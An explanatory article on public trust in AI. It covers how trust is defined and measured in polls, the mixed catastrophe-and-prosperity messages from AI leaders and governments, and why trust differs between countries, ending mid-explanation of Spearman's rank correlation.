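# Public trust in AI and the effect of mixed messages about catastrophe and prosperity

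## What is trust in AI, and what is the public told about AI's future?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, or on the companies and governments that build and govern them, when a failure would harm those people. Polling firms and universities have tracked it closely since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and people began using AI knowingly. The results matter to companies seeking customers and to politicians deciding how tightly to regulate AI, and they vary considerably by country.

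The public hears that AI could kill everyone or slip out of human control, and also that it will cure diseases and make the world much richer. Scientists, investors, ministers and the heads of companies that build AI spread these forecasts, and several of the company heads spread both. Any claim about how the forecasts affect trust rests on surveys and experiments, so it depends on what their designers meant by "trust".

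### Trust and its objects

Much research on trust in AI borrows its definition from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as the willingness of one party to be vulnerable to the actions of another. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. By this definition, a hospital patient who accepts an AI system's reading of a scan without a second opinion trusts the system, while a patient who has a radiologist recheck every image may like the system but has not yet had to trust it.

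Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also named three qualities by which people judge whether someone is trustworthy. Ability is competence at a particular task, so a good accountant may be a bad surgeon. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster accepts, such as telling the truth and keeping promises.

Americans rate AI companies higher on ability than on benevolence or integrity. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) published a survey of 1,048 US adults that the polling firm Morning Consult ran on 6 May 2026. Of those surveyed, 24% agreed that AI companies are innovative and have built impressive technology (roughly ability). Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do (roughly benevolence), and 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks (integrity).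 12% called the companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 48,340 people in 47 countries, who thought better of AI's technical ability than of its safety, security and ethical use. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund that study, which a University of Melbourne team ran independently.

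The 1995 scheme fits software imperfectly. An AI system has abilities, but goodwill and principles belong to people and institutions, and someone who doubts the benevolence of "AI" is probably thinking of whoever owns it. Researchers therefore have to specify the object of trust, whether the technology, a company, its leaders, or a government that regulates it, because the answer depends on that choice. Morning Consult asked Americans who can be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes. The scores were +16 for respondents themselves, +7 for their family members, −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government.

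Trustworthiness is whether a system or institution deserves reliance, regardless of how people feel about it. People can trust an unreliable system or avoid a reliable one. Trust is well founded when it rises and falls with evidence of trustworthiness, so a fall in trust is sometimes a good sign. Gillespie and colleagues found that willingness to rely on AI had declined since late 2022 in most of the 17 countries they had also surveyed then. They suspect that people who used the new chatbots more became more aware of the errors these systems make. If so, part of the decline corrected misplaced trust, though the surveys cannot confirm this explanation.

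Using AI does not prove that someone trusts it either, since an employee may use a chatbot because a manager insists. In the 47 countries, 66% of people used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, yet 54% were wary of trusting it. In the United States, Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who did not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

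Optimism about AI differs from trust because it is a prediction about the world. Someone can expect AI to find new cancer drugs and still refuse to let it use their own medical records. Most of the people Gillespie and colleagues surveyed were both optimistic and worried. Much of the research on catastrophe and prosperity measures worry, excitement or support for regulation, none of which can replace asking people whether they trust AI.

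### What surveys ask

Even questions that contain the word "trust" may have little in common. In the AI Monitor, a yearly international survey by the French polling company Ipsos, people rate how far they agree that they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The question covers only trust in companies on privacy, so a person could agree and still think that a company's chatbot invents facts.

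Gillespie and colleagues ask about willingness to trust AI systems, both in general and in three applications: generative AI (systems that produce text or images), AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. This measure comes closest to the 1995 definition because it concerns readiness to rely on the system. They measure perceived trustworthiness, acceptance, use and emotions with separate questions, so they can report that these diverge.

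Morning Consult asks a looser question: "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Respondents must decide for themselves what "AI" is and what they would be trusting it to do. The firm also tracks thousands of commercial brands, using the same question about conduct for each: whether people trust it "to do the right thing".

In the spring of 2026, the firm's results varied widely with the question. About 63% of American adults trusted AI only a little or not at all, and AI companies had a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, but the ChatGPT brand had a net score of +18. A journalist could use these figures to report either that Americans distrust AI or that they trust its best-known product. An average of 58% of American adults answered "don't know" or gave no opinion about the leading AI brands, so on average the brands' net scores reflect the views of a minority.

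### How to read the numbers

Most polls report an agreement share, the percentage of people who pick certain answers, so the result depends on which answers count. The 63% above adds the 27% of Americans who trust AI "a little" to the 36% who do not trust it at all, and Morning Consult put it under a heading about Americans who distrust AI. Adding the same 27% to the people who trust AI "some" or "a lot" shows that 64% of Americans trust AI at least a little. The 54% whom Gillespie and colleagues describe as wary similarly includes both people who are unsure and people who are unwilling.

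The margin of error is how far a poll's result may be from the true figure because the pollster questioned only a sample of people. For a random sample of n people and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin is about 1 divided by the square root of n, which is 3 percentage points for 1,048 people. Both polls in a comparison have sampling error, so two polls of that size need a gap of about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose by nine points, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the August 2025 poll was of similar size. The fall in the share who trust it "a lot", from 16% to 15%, could easily be due to chance. Some international surveys question only 300 people in a country, which raises the margin for a single figure to nearly 6 points.

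That arithmetic assumes that everyone in the country had a known chance of selection. Probability samples come close to this. For example, the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, recruits its US panel by drawing home addresses at random. Online panels are cheaper. People sign up to answer surveys, often for small rewards, and the pollster picks a set that matches the population on a few traits. Gillespie and colleagues used panels of this kind, with 1,001 to 1,098 people in each country, and matched them to official statistics on gender, age and region. But 51% of their respondents had a university education, far above the share among adults in countries such as India or Nigeria, and people who never go online had no way to take part. The margin of error doesn't account for these gaps. They probably matter most for comparisons between rich and poor countries, because the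 panels leave out far more people in the poor ones.

None of this shows what causes trust to change. To find out, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign participants to read different texts. Half might read a warning that AI could cause human extinction while the other half read about something else, and then everyone answers the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. These experiments can miss small effects, because splitting 1,000 people into two groups of 500 raises the margin of error on the difference between them to about 6 percentage points. Participants also usually answer within minutes of reading, and many would have skipped the text at home.

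Without such a design, it is easy to see effects that may not exist. In *Perceptions of AI*, a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA, Sanchis (2026) noted that news stories presenting AI as a trusted partner had become more prominent while public trust rose, and suggested that the message might be resonating. But by her count, signals of trust in news coverage fell from 35% to 26% between 2025 and 2026, while the share of the public who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%. CARMA's question also uses trust in a fourth sense. People chose one emotion from a list that included excitement, fear, indifference and anger, so a respondent who trusted AI but feared it more would have counted as fearful.

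### The two messages and their senders

A catastrophe message is a public statement that AI could cause extinction, loss of human control or mass death. The broader academic term is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A prosperity message is a public statement that AI will bring large gains in growth, health, science or living standards. The public receives mixed messages when it hears both, often from the same speakers.

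Stories of AI catastrophe and prosperity were circulating together before ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) is based on interviews with 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that popular stories ran to two extremes, threat and "myopic solutionism", the habit of presenting AI as the answer to every problem. They described hopeful stories that were too optimistic or gave AI magical powers, and fearful ones about superintelligent machines taking over or, on a smaller scale, AI threatening a person's job or safety. They blamed the media, science fiction and large technology companies, all of which gain from attention. The study did not examine the stories themselves, so it is better evidence of the experts' frustration than of what the public had heard.

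Some of the people building AI have said publicly that it could bring both catastrophe and prosperity. In 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that year and later ran it, said that AI would most likely bring about the end of the world but that great companies would appear in the meantime. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, he told an interviewer that the best case was "so unbelievably good" that it was hard to imagine, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

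The warnings became organised in spring 2023. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading companies: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, which made it easy to sign, and the support of such prominent insiders made it hard to dismiss as the view of outsiders.

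A week later the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. Governments soon combined the two themes. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a British summit in November 2023, opens with AI's potential to enhance "human wellbeing, peace and prosperity" and later warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

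Meanwhile, company leaders began estimating the probability of disaster. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and added that the good outcome was more likely. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Musk was talking about the end of humanity, while "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people would survive. Neither figure came with a deadline or a method, so they are best read as indications of how seriously each speaker takes the danger.

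Amodei also wrote one of the fullest prosperity messages, the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). It argues that AI could fit a century of progress in biology and medicine into a decade or less. It says that "most people are underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be", and that most people underestimate the risks too. Altman had promised "massive prosperity" in an essay the month before. Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement, told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that AI's effect would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

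Governments have since emphasised prosperity. In January 2025 the British government launched a plan to spread AI through the economy and put the possible gain at up to £47 billion a year. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised "a new golden age of human flourishing". In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina argued in the *Financial Times* that AI needs legal freedom to reach its economic potential, and proposed companies run by AI agents. As Sanchis recounts, the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied four days later that such companies could escape human control. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political network called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to rapid AI development.

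The warnings continued, and by 2026 some were accompanied by action. Early in the year Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of cybersecurity threats. In July, The Business Times reports, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI firms signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. Sceptics have long dismissed such warnings as advertising for the power of the products. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk backed the idea, but Amodei still wrote in his essay that "AI can enormously improve the quality of human life".

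The public debate about AI covers more than extinction and abundance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates about the technology. They also cite earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, which sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk; effective accelerationism, the view that faster development is itself a moral good; a balanced view of the risks; and a focus on immediate harms, which AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

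### What the news passes on

Few people read the essays of chief executives, and they meet the messages through news reports instead. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000 served as a comparison. The study used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write each article's moral in one sentence, reduce the moral to a few keywords and classify the tone as positive, neutral or negative.

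Keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism" marked the North American stories about AI, while "progress" and "prosperity" were more common elsewhere. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from the other regions. Much of that gap seems to come from the generally negative tone of North American coverage. Piper and Pearman's model put the chance that an article about AI was negative at 33.1% in North America and 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but the chance was even higher for North American articles on other subjects, at 40.8%. When they compared stories of similar tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper.

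The adjustment for tone is questionable. A story may be negative because its point is a warning. If so, holding tone constant removes part of what is being studied. Piper and Pearman accept that their analysis cannot establish causation. Their published instructions for judging tone also include a question about how a story presents AI, which is an odd question for an article on another subject, so the comparison behind the "general gloom" reading is weaker than it looks.

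The sample also has no European outlets, and it includes English-language papers such as *China Daily*, which most people in China do not read. The two models' keyword choices agreed only weakly to moderately, although human readers judged most of the keywords relevant. "Caution" is a wide category that covers privacy, fairness, accountability and even trust, so it cannot show how often readers came across the idea of extinction.

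News coverage of AI's harms seems to mention existential risk only rarely. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In North American coverage of these effects, existential risks accounted for 6.7% and societal risks for 50.9%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related six-country analysis, found that when American outlets covered safety failures, right-leaning ones wrote about AI wiping out humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems with weak guardrails. The researchers' software could not retrieve most articles, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented.

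Both collections end in the autumn of 2024. For 2026 the best available count is Sanchis's count for CARMA, which covers 6,006 articles from 45 markets between January and June. She classed 47% of the coverage as positive, down from 57% in 2025, and found that mentions of opportunities outnumbered mentions of risks by 67% to 33%. CARMA does not explain how it coded the articles, and it sells advice to public relations departments, so small changes in its figures deserve little weight, but the two-to-one balance is large enough to take more seriously. Much of it may reflect who was commenting. Chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the commentators, and stories that featured chief executives were the most favourable. Academics, whose views on AI the public trusted most in CARMA's survey, made up 14%.

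## How much does trust in AI differ between countries?

Surveys of trust in AI find large gaps between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of Nigerians were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25% of Finns. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found that 87% of people in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI. People in poorer countries usually report more trust than people in rich ones. But the international survey with the most careful sampling found almost no difference between the two groups, though it measured excitement and concern rather than trust. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how pollsters find their respondents.

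### The main surveys and their sponsors

Most comparisons draw on four surveys. Ipsos ran the 2026 wave of its AI Monitor in the spring, Gillespie and colleagues ran a survey for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and the American public relations firm Edelman polled five countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the fourth survey, by the Pew Research Center.

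| Survey | Dates | People | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | March to April 2026 | 23,532 adults in 32 countries | Excitement, nervousness, perceived benefits, trust in companies with personal data |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 adults in 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI systems |
| Edelman | October 2025 | About 5,000 people in 5 countries | Trust in AI as a technology |
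| Poushter and colleagues | January to June 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two US samples of 3,605 and 5,023 | Concern and excitement, trust in governments to regulate AI |

The surveys' wording differs as much as their topics do. Gillespie and colleagues asked each person about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random. They asked how willing the person was to rely on its output and to share information with it, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Edelman asked "How much do you trust the below technology?" on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust.

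Pew asked respondents whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its AI Monitor, Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, so the same person can agree with both. A country can therefore have a high excitement score from Ipsos and a low one from Pew even if people answer consistently.

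Three of the four sponsors sell something related to the results. Ipsos does market research for companies, and it published its 2025 findings under the title *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. KPMG advises businesses on adopting AI. Edelman sells advice on winning trust, and in its slides it advises companies to build trust so that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can spread. Richard Edelman (2025), whose family the firm is named after, presented the poll in *Fortune* as evidence of "a soft underbelly of the AI boom". Pew is a non-profit that takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts.

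I don't think these interests make the numbers wrong, since commercial pollsters lose customers when their polls are bad. But they do affect how firms interpret the numbers. A firm that sells trust-building will tend to describe low trust as a problem for clients to solve, when it might be a sensible response to unreliable products.

### Trust in AI systems

Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. In countries that the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging economies, 57% were willing, compared with 39% in those it classifies as advanced. The highest shares after Nigeria's were in India (76%), Egypt (71%), China (68%) and the United Arab Emirates (65%). The lowest after Finland's were in Japan (28%), the Czech Republic (31%) and Germany (32%). The United States (41%) and the United Kingdom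 (42%) ranked in the lower middle.

Trust varied much less by the use of AI than by country. People were most willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) and least willing to trust it in hiring and promotion (42%), a gap of 10 points, compared with 54 points between Nigeria and Finland. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute this to the direct benefits of better diagnosis and to trust in doctors, so a question about trust in an AI system partly measures trust in the people who use it.

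Among the five countries Edelman surveyed, trust in AI was far higher in China (87%) and Brazil (67%) than in Germany (39%), the United Kingdom (36%) and the United States (32%). Edelman also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI, and counted the two most positive answers as embracing it and the two most negative as rejecting it. In China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. In Brazil only 35% embraced it, about half the share who trusted AI, so many Brazilians trust the technology without being enthusiastic about its spread.

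National averages also hide large differences between age groups in some countries. In the United Kingdom, 59% of people aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. This 41-point gap is larger than the 31-point gap between the national averages of the United Kingdom and Brazil. In China, all three age groups were within two points of each other.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) puts average net trust at about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, and says that distrust is "almost entirely concentrated" in rich English-speaking countries. The Melbourne results do not support that, since the six countries least willing to trust AI were Finland, Japan, the Czech Republic, Germany, France and the Netherlands, none of which is mainly English-speaking.

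Surveys disagree most clearly about Japan. Morning Consult calls it "a case study in AI trust takeoff", because the shares of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each rose by 15.5 points in a year and trust rose too. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. Trust may have recovered after 2024. The two questions also ask about trust in different things, so people could like a chatbot brand more each year and still be unwilling to act on what AI systems tell them.

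### Countries that do not fit the pattern

Countries do not divide neatly into optimistic poorer ones that trust AI and its regulators and anxious rich ones that trust neither. The table below compares the willingness to trust AI that Gillespie and colleagues measured with three results from Poushter and colleagues. All figures are percentages of adults.

| Country | Willing to trust AI systems | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI |
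|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 24 | 20 | 46 |
| India | 76 | 19 | 16 | 89 |
| South Africa | 62 | 30 | 18 | 64 |
| Brazil | 55 | 48 | 10 | 36 |
| Israel | 51 | 21 | 29 | 72 |
| Greece | 46 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| South Korea | 44 | 16 | 22 | 55 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 39 | 13 | 57 |
| United States | 41 | 50 | 10 | 44 |
| Australia | 36 | 49 | 13 | 65 |
| Germany | 32 | 29 | 17 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 28 | 16 | 41 |

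Brazilians are as concerned about AI as Americans but much more willing to trust it. Germans are among the least willing to trust AI, but fewer than a third are mainly concerned about it, and 70% trust their country to regulate it. South Korea has the lowest level of concern of the 25 countries in the Pew survey, but only 44% of South Koreans are willing to trust AI. Australians are wary of AI but trust their country to regulate it. Only 30% of Australians think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the lowest share of any country in the Melbourne study, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

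Surveys differ on how worried Japanese people are about AI. In the AI Monitor, they show little nervousness and only middling excitement, and Poushter and colleagues found that 55% were equally concerned and excited. But 70% of Japanese respondents in the Melbourne study were worried. This is partly because the Melbourne researchers asked people how worried they felt on a five-point scale and counted the middle answer, "moderately", as worried. When they asked about willingness to trust, they did not count the middle answer as willing. So people who tend to choose the middle of a scale will look both worried and distrustful.

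Singapore is a different exception. Singaporeans say they are nervous about AI in the Ipsos surveys, but half of them were willing to trust AI systems in the Melbourne study, and a large majority trust their government to regulate AI. People can be nervous about a technology and still rely on it if they expect someone competent to step in when it goes wrong.

Across countries, trust in AI is nearly unrelated to trust in its regulators. For the 23 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the first and last columns of the table is about 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Without India, it is slightly below zero. This country-level result does not show that individuals separate the two. Among individuals, Gillespie and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.67) between trust in AI and the belief that existing safeguards are adequate.

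### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew asked people how far they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had some or a lot of trust in their own country. The share was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%). Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their own country and 47% not.

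In 2025, Ipsos similarly asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, compared with 31% in the United States and an average of 54% across 30 countries. The American figure is 13 points below Pew's, probably in part because Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked Americans about "the United States", which could include the courts, the states and whichever party they would like to see in power. Answers to Pew's question still differed by party, with 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusting the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

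More people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, which build most of the leading systems. The median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Only 33% of Canadians, 25% of Swedes and 21% of the French trusted the United States. Trust in China was lowest among Japanese people (7%) and Americans (13%).

These medians come mostly from rich countries, and the order changes elsewhere. In Indonesia, 64% trusted China to regulate AI and 54% trusted the United States. In South Africa, the figures were 57% and 50%. In Nigeria, 79% trusted China, 79% trusted the United States and 72% trusted the EU, but only 46% trusted their own country. Nigerians' high trust in foreign regulators may reflect admiration for those countries' technology or wealth. It is unlikely to come from experience of their AI rules, which do not protect Nigerians.

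People's trust in a power such as the United States or the EU to regulate AI seems to depend more on their general opinion of that power than on its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The equivalent figures for the EU in Poland were 61% and 17%. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable opinion of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

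Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Even so, 73% of people in India thought existing safeguards were adequate, compared with 23% in Finland and New Zealand. People in countries covered by the EU's AI Act rated their safeguards no better than people in other advanced economies did. The researchers suggest that this is because the first obligations under the Act took effect in February 2025, just after the survey ended.

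Governments use AI as well as regulate it, for example to decide on benefits, police borders or answer questions from the public. Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Two in five had low confidence in their government. In 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Ireland, Spain and Italy, half or more lacked confidence. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence.

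People most trusted universities and healthcare institutions to use AI, and in emerging economies even big technology companies were trusted more than the government, by 84% to 65%. In the Ipsos survey of 2025, 54% of people trusted their government on AI and only 48% trusted companies with their data, but Ipsos asked about governments as regulators and companies as keepers of personal data, while the Melbourne team asked about both as users of AI. People can reasonably think that a state should regulate technology companies and also that it would be worse than they are at running a chatbot.

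Edelman asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In the United States, 71% trusted friends and family, 53% scientists and AI researchers, 27% chief executives and 24% government leaders. The German and British results were similar. Trust in chief executives was higher in Brazil, at 54%, and in China, at 83%, so audiences in different countries are likely to respond quite differently to the same speech by the head of an AI company.

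### Using AI without trusting it

Low trust has not stopped people from using AI. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 63% of people across the 32 countries said they use AI tools they do not always trust. In the Melbourne study, the share of people who used AI regularly was 20 percentage points higher than the share willing to trust it.

In most countries, more people use AI than are willing to trust it, but the size of the gap varies a great deal. In Finland, 55% used AI regularly and 25% were willing to trust it. In Lithuania, 69% used it and 34% were willing to trust it. Hungary was unusual in that more people were willing to trust AI (54%) than used it (50%). Among individuals, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for roughly a quarter of the differences in how often people use AI. Other influences, such as job, age and access to the tools, must account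 for the rest.

Workplace evidence suggests that people who use AI without trusting it don't necessarily check its answers carefully. About two in three employees who used AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. So people sometimes rely on AI more than their stated distrust would suggest, perhaps because they are in a hurry and the consequences of an error seem minor. A survey that records only attitudes would miss this reliance.

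Distrust keeps some people from using AI. Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they did not use it more, and let them choose several reasons. In the United States 43% chose "I do not trust AI technology", compared with 37% in Germany, 34% in the United Kingdom, 16% in Brazil and 5% in China. In Germany (41%) and the United Kingdom (38%), more people said they felt no need to use AI than said they distrusted it. In the United States 33% felt no need to use it, and 31% said they had no interest in it.

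### How far the surveys can be compared

The biggest problem with comparing countries is that the surveys reach different kinds of people in each one. Edelman warns that in countries where fewer people are online, internet samples tend to be younger, more urban and richer than the population. The Melbourne study has a similar problem with education. In its samples, 87% of people in India had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 35% in Finland and 31% in Germany. Its data therefore compare a highly educated part of India's population with something much closer to a cross-section of Germany's, and the study also found that university-educated people trust AI more.

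Pew interviewed people in person in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil, and by phone in most of the richer countries. In early 2025, 35% of Indian adults told Pew they had heard nothing at all about AI, and another 19% gave no answer. In Nigeria, 32% had heard nothing. Gillespie and colleagues, who finished their survey that January, reported that 92% of people in each country used AI regularly. Both findings cannot be true of the same population, and Gillespie and colleagues' figures for India and Nigeria describe an educated, connected minority.

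Surveys also differ on whether people in richer or poorer countries know more about AI. In the Melbourne study, 64% of people in emerging economies reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, compared with 46% in advanced ones. Pew found that people in richer countries had heard much more about it, with a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot.

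Much of the contrast between rich and poor countries disappears when pollsters reach more of the population. Gillespie and colleagues found that 74% of people in emerging economies felt excited about AI, compared with 51% in advanced economies. When Pew's countries are grouped the same way, an average of 16% of people were mainly excited in both groups, while 32% in emerging economies and 37% in advanced ones were mainly concerned. In India, 79% said AI products excited them in the 2026 AI Monitor, but 16% were mainly excited in the Pew survey. Adding the 39% who told Pew they were equally excited and concerned brings the total to only 55%.

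Pew's results do not show that the whole gap in trust is an illusion, because Pew did not ask people whether they trust AI systems, and many people in poorer countries did not answer its question (26% in India, for example). Indians also expressed very high trust in their country to regulate AI when interviewers visited them at home. But 89% trusted India to regulate AI and 35% had never heard of AI before the interview, so at least 24% were in both groups. Those people's answers cannot be about AI policy and probably express confidence in the Indian state.

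A second problem is that people in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, or to choose high numbers on a scale. Edelman's results from China look like an example. For every group Edelman listed, at least 80% of Chinese respondents trusted that group to tell the truth about generative AI, including journalists (84%), chief executives (83%) and online influencers (84%). Among Americans, the figures ranged from 24% to 71%. The 87% of Chinese people who trust AI is close to the Chinese figures for these other groups, so it doesn't show special trust in AI. Edelman did not ask people in China about government leaders or regulators, and some may have been cautious about answering other questions too.

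The Melbourne study shows signs of the same habit. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the only countries where most people agreed that there is too much regulation of AI. Most people in those countries also agreed that international law should regulate AI. A person could hold both views, for instance by wanting one global rule instead of many national ones, but it seems more likely that a number of respondents were just agreeing with the statements put to them.

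Questions that make people choose between two opposite statements avoid this problem, because respondents can't simply agree. When Edelman asked whether generative AI would lift people out of poverty or force more people into it, 73% of people in China chose the hopeful option, compared with 33% in the United States. Across five such questions, the gap between the two countries ranged from 26 to 40 points, smaller than the 55-point gap in trust but still very large. Chinese optimism about AI appears to be real, even if the 87% figure exaggerates it.

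The Chinese figure also varies more than sampling error would explain. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents in China trusted AI, 15 points below the October poll, while the American figure was 32% both times. Chinese opinion might have shifted, but a change in the mix of respondents is at least as plausible.

The last problem is that international averages can change when the list of countries does. Ipsos counts every country equally in its averages, and it went from 30 countries in 2025 to 32 in 2026. If the average for excitement were 52% in 30 countries and two countries with 80% joined, the new average would be nearly 54% without anyone changing their mind. Small discrepancies of this kind already exist. For 2025, Ipsos put nervousness at 53%, while Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a summary by an AI institute at Stanford University, gave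 52%. The full chapter, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), notes that Ipsos supplied data for China that it may not have published itself, which could account for the one-point difference.

Cross-country averages like the Melbourne team's 46% don't measure world opinion. That figure gives Estonia about as much weight as India, and only 17 of the 47 countries it covers are emerging economies, although most of the world's people live in such countries.

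Trends are more reliable when researchers ask the same question in the same countries, but even then results can conflict. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Brazilians willing to rely on AI fell from 67% in 2022 to 53% in 2024, while Edelman found that trust in AI in Brazil rose by 14 points between November 2023 and October 2025. Brazilians may have lost trust and then regained it, or they may have come to like AI more while becoming more careful about acting on its answers. The two surveys overlap for only about a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

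## Why do some countries trust AI more than others?

Differences in how pollsters find respondents explain some, but not all, of the gap between countries. Researchers have proposed that people trust AI more where they expect to gain from it, trust their institutions, or know and use AI more, or where incomes are lower and democracy is weaker. Others point to what the media and governments say. Surveys of individuals support several of these ideas, particularly optimism about technology and trust in institutions. But a factor linked to trust among individuals does not necessarily explain why countries differ. In a side-by-side comparison of Japan and the United Kingdom, for example, trust in institutions explains none of the difference.

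### Expected economic gain

In its 2025 survey, Ipsos noted that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those most convinced that it would help their economies. The 2026 AI Monitor shows a similar relationship between the share of people who say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and the share who expect AI to improve their country's economy. This comparison covers ten of the surveyed countries: China, India, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia, Italy, Japan, Australia, Great Britain and Canada. Neither question measures trust.

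Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely two rankings agree. To calculate it, rank the countries from 1 to 10 on each question and take the difference, d, between each country's two ranks. Then square the differences and add them up. For n countries, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

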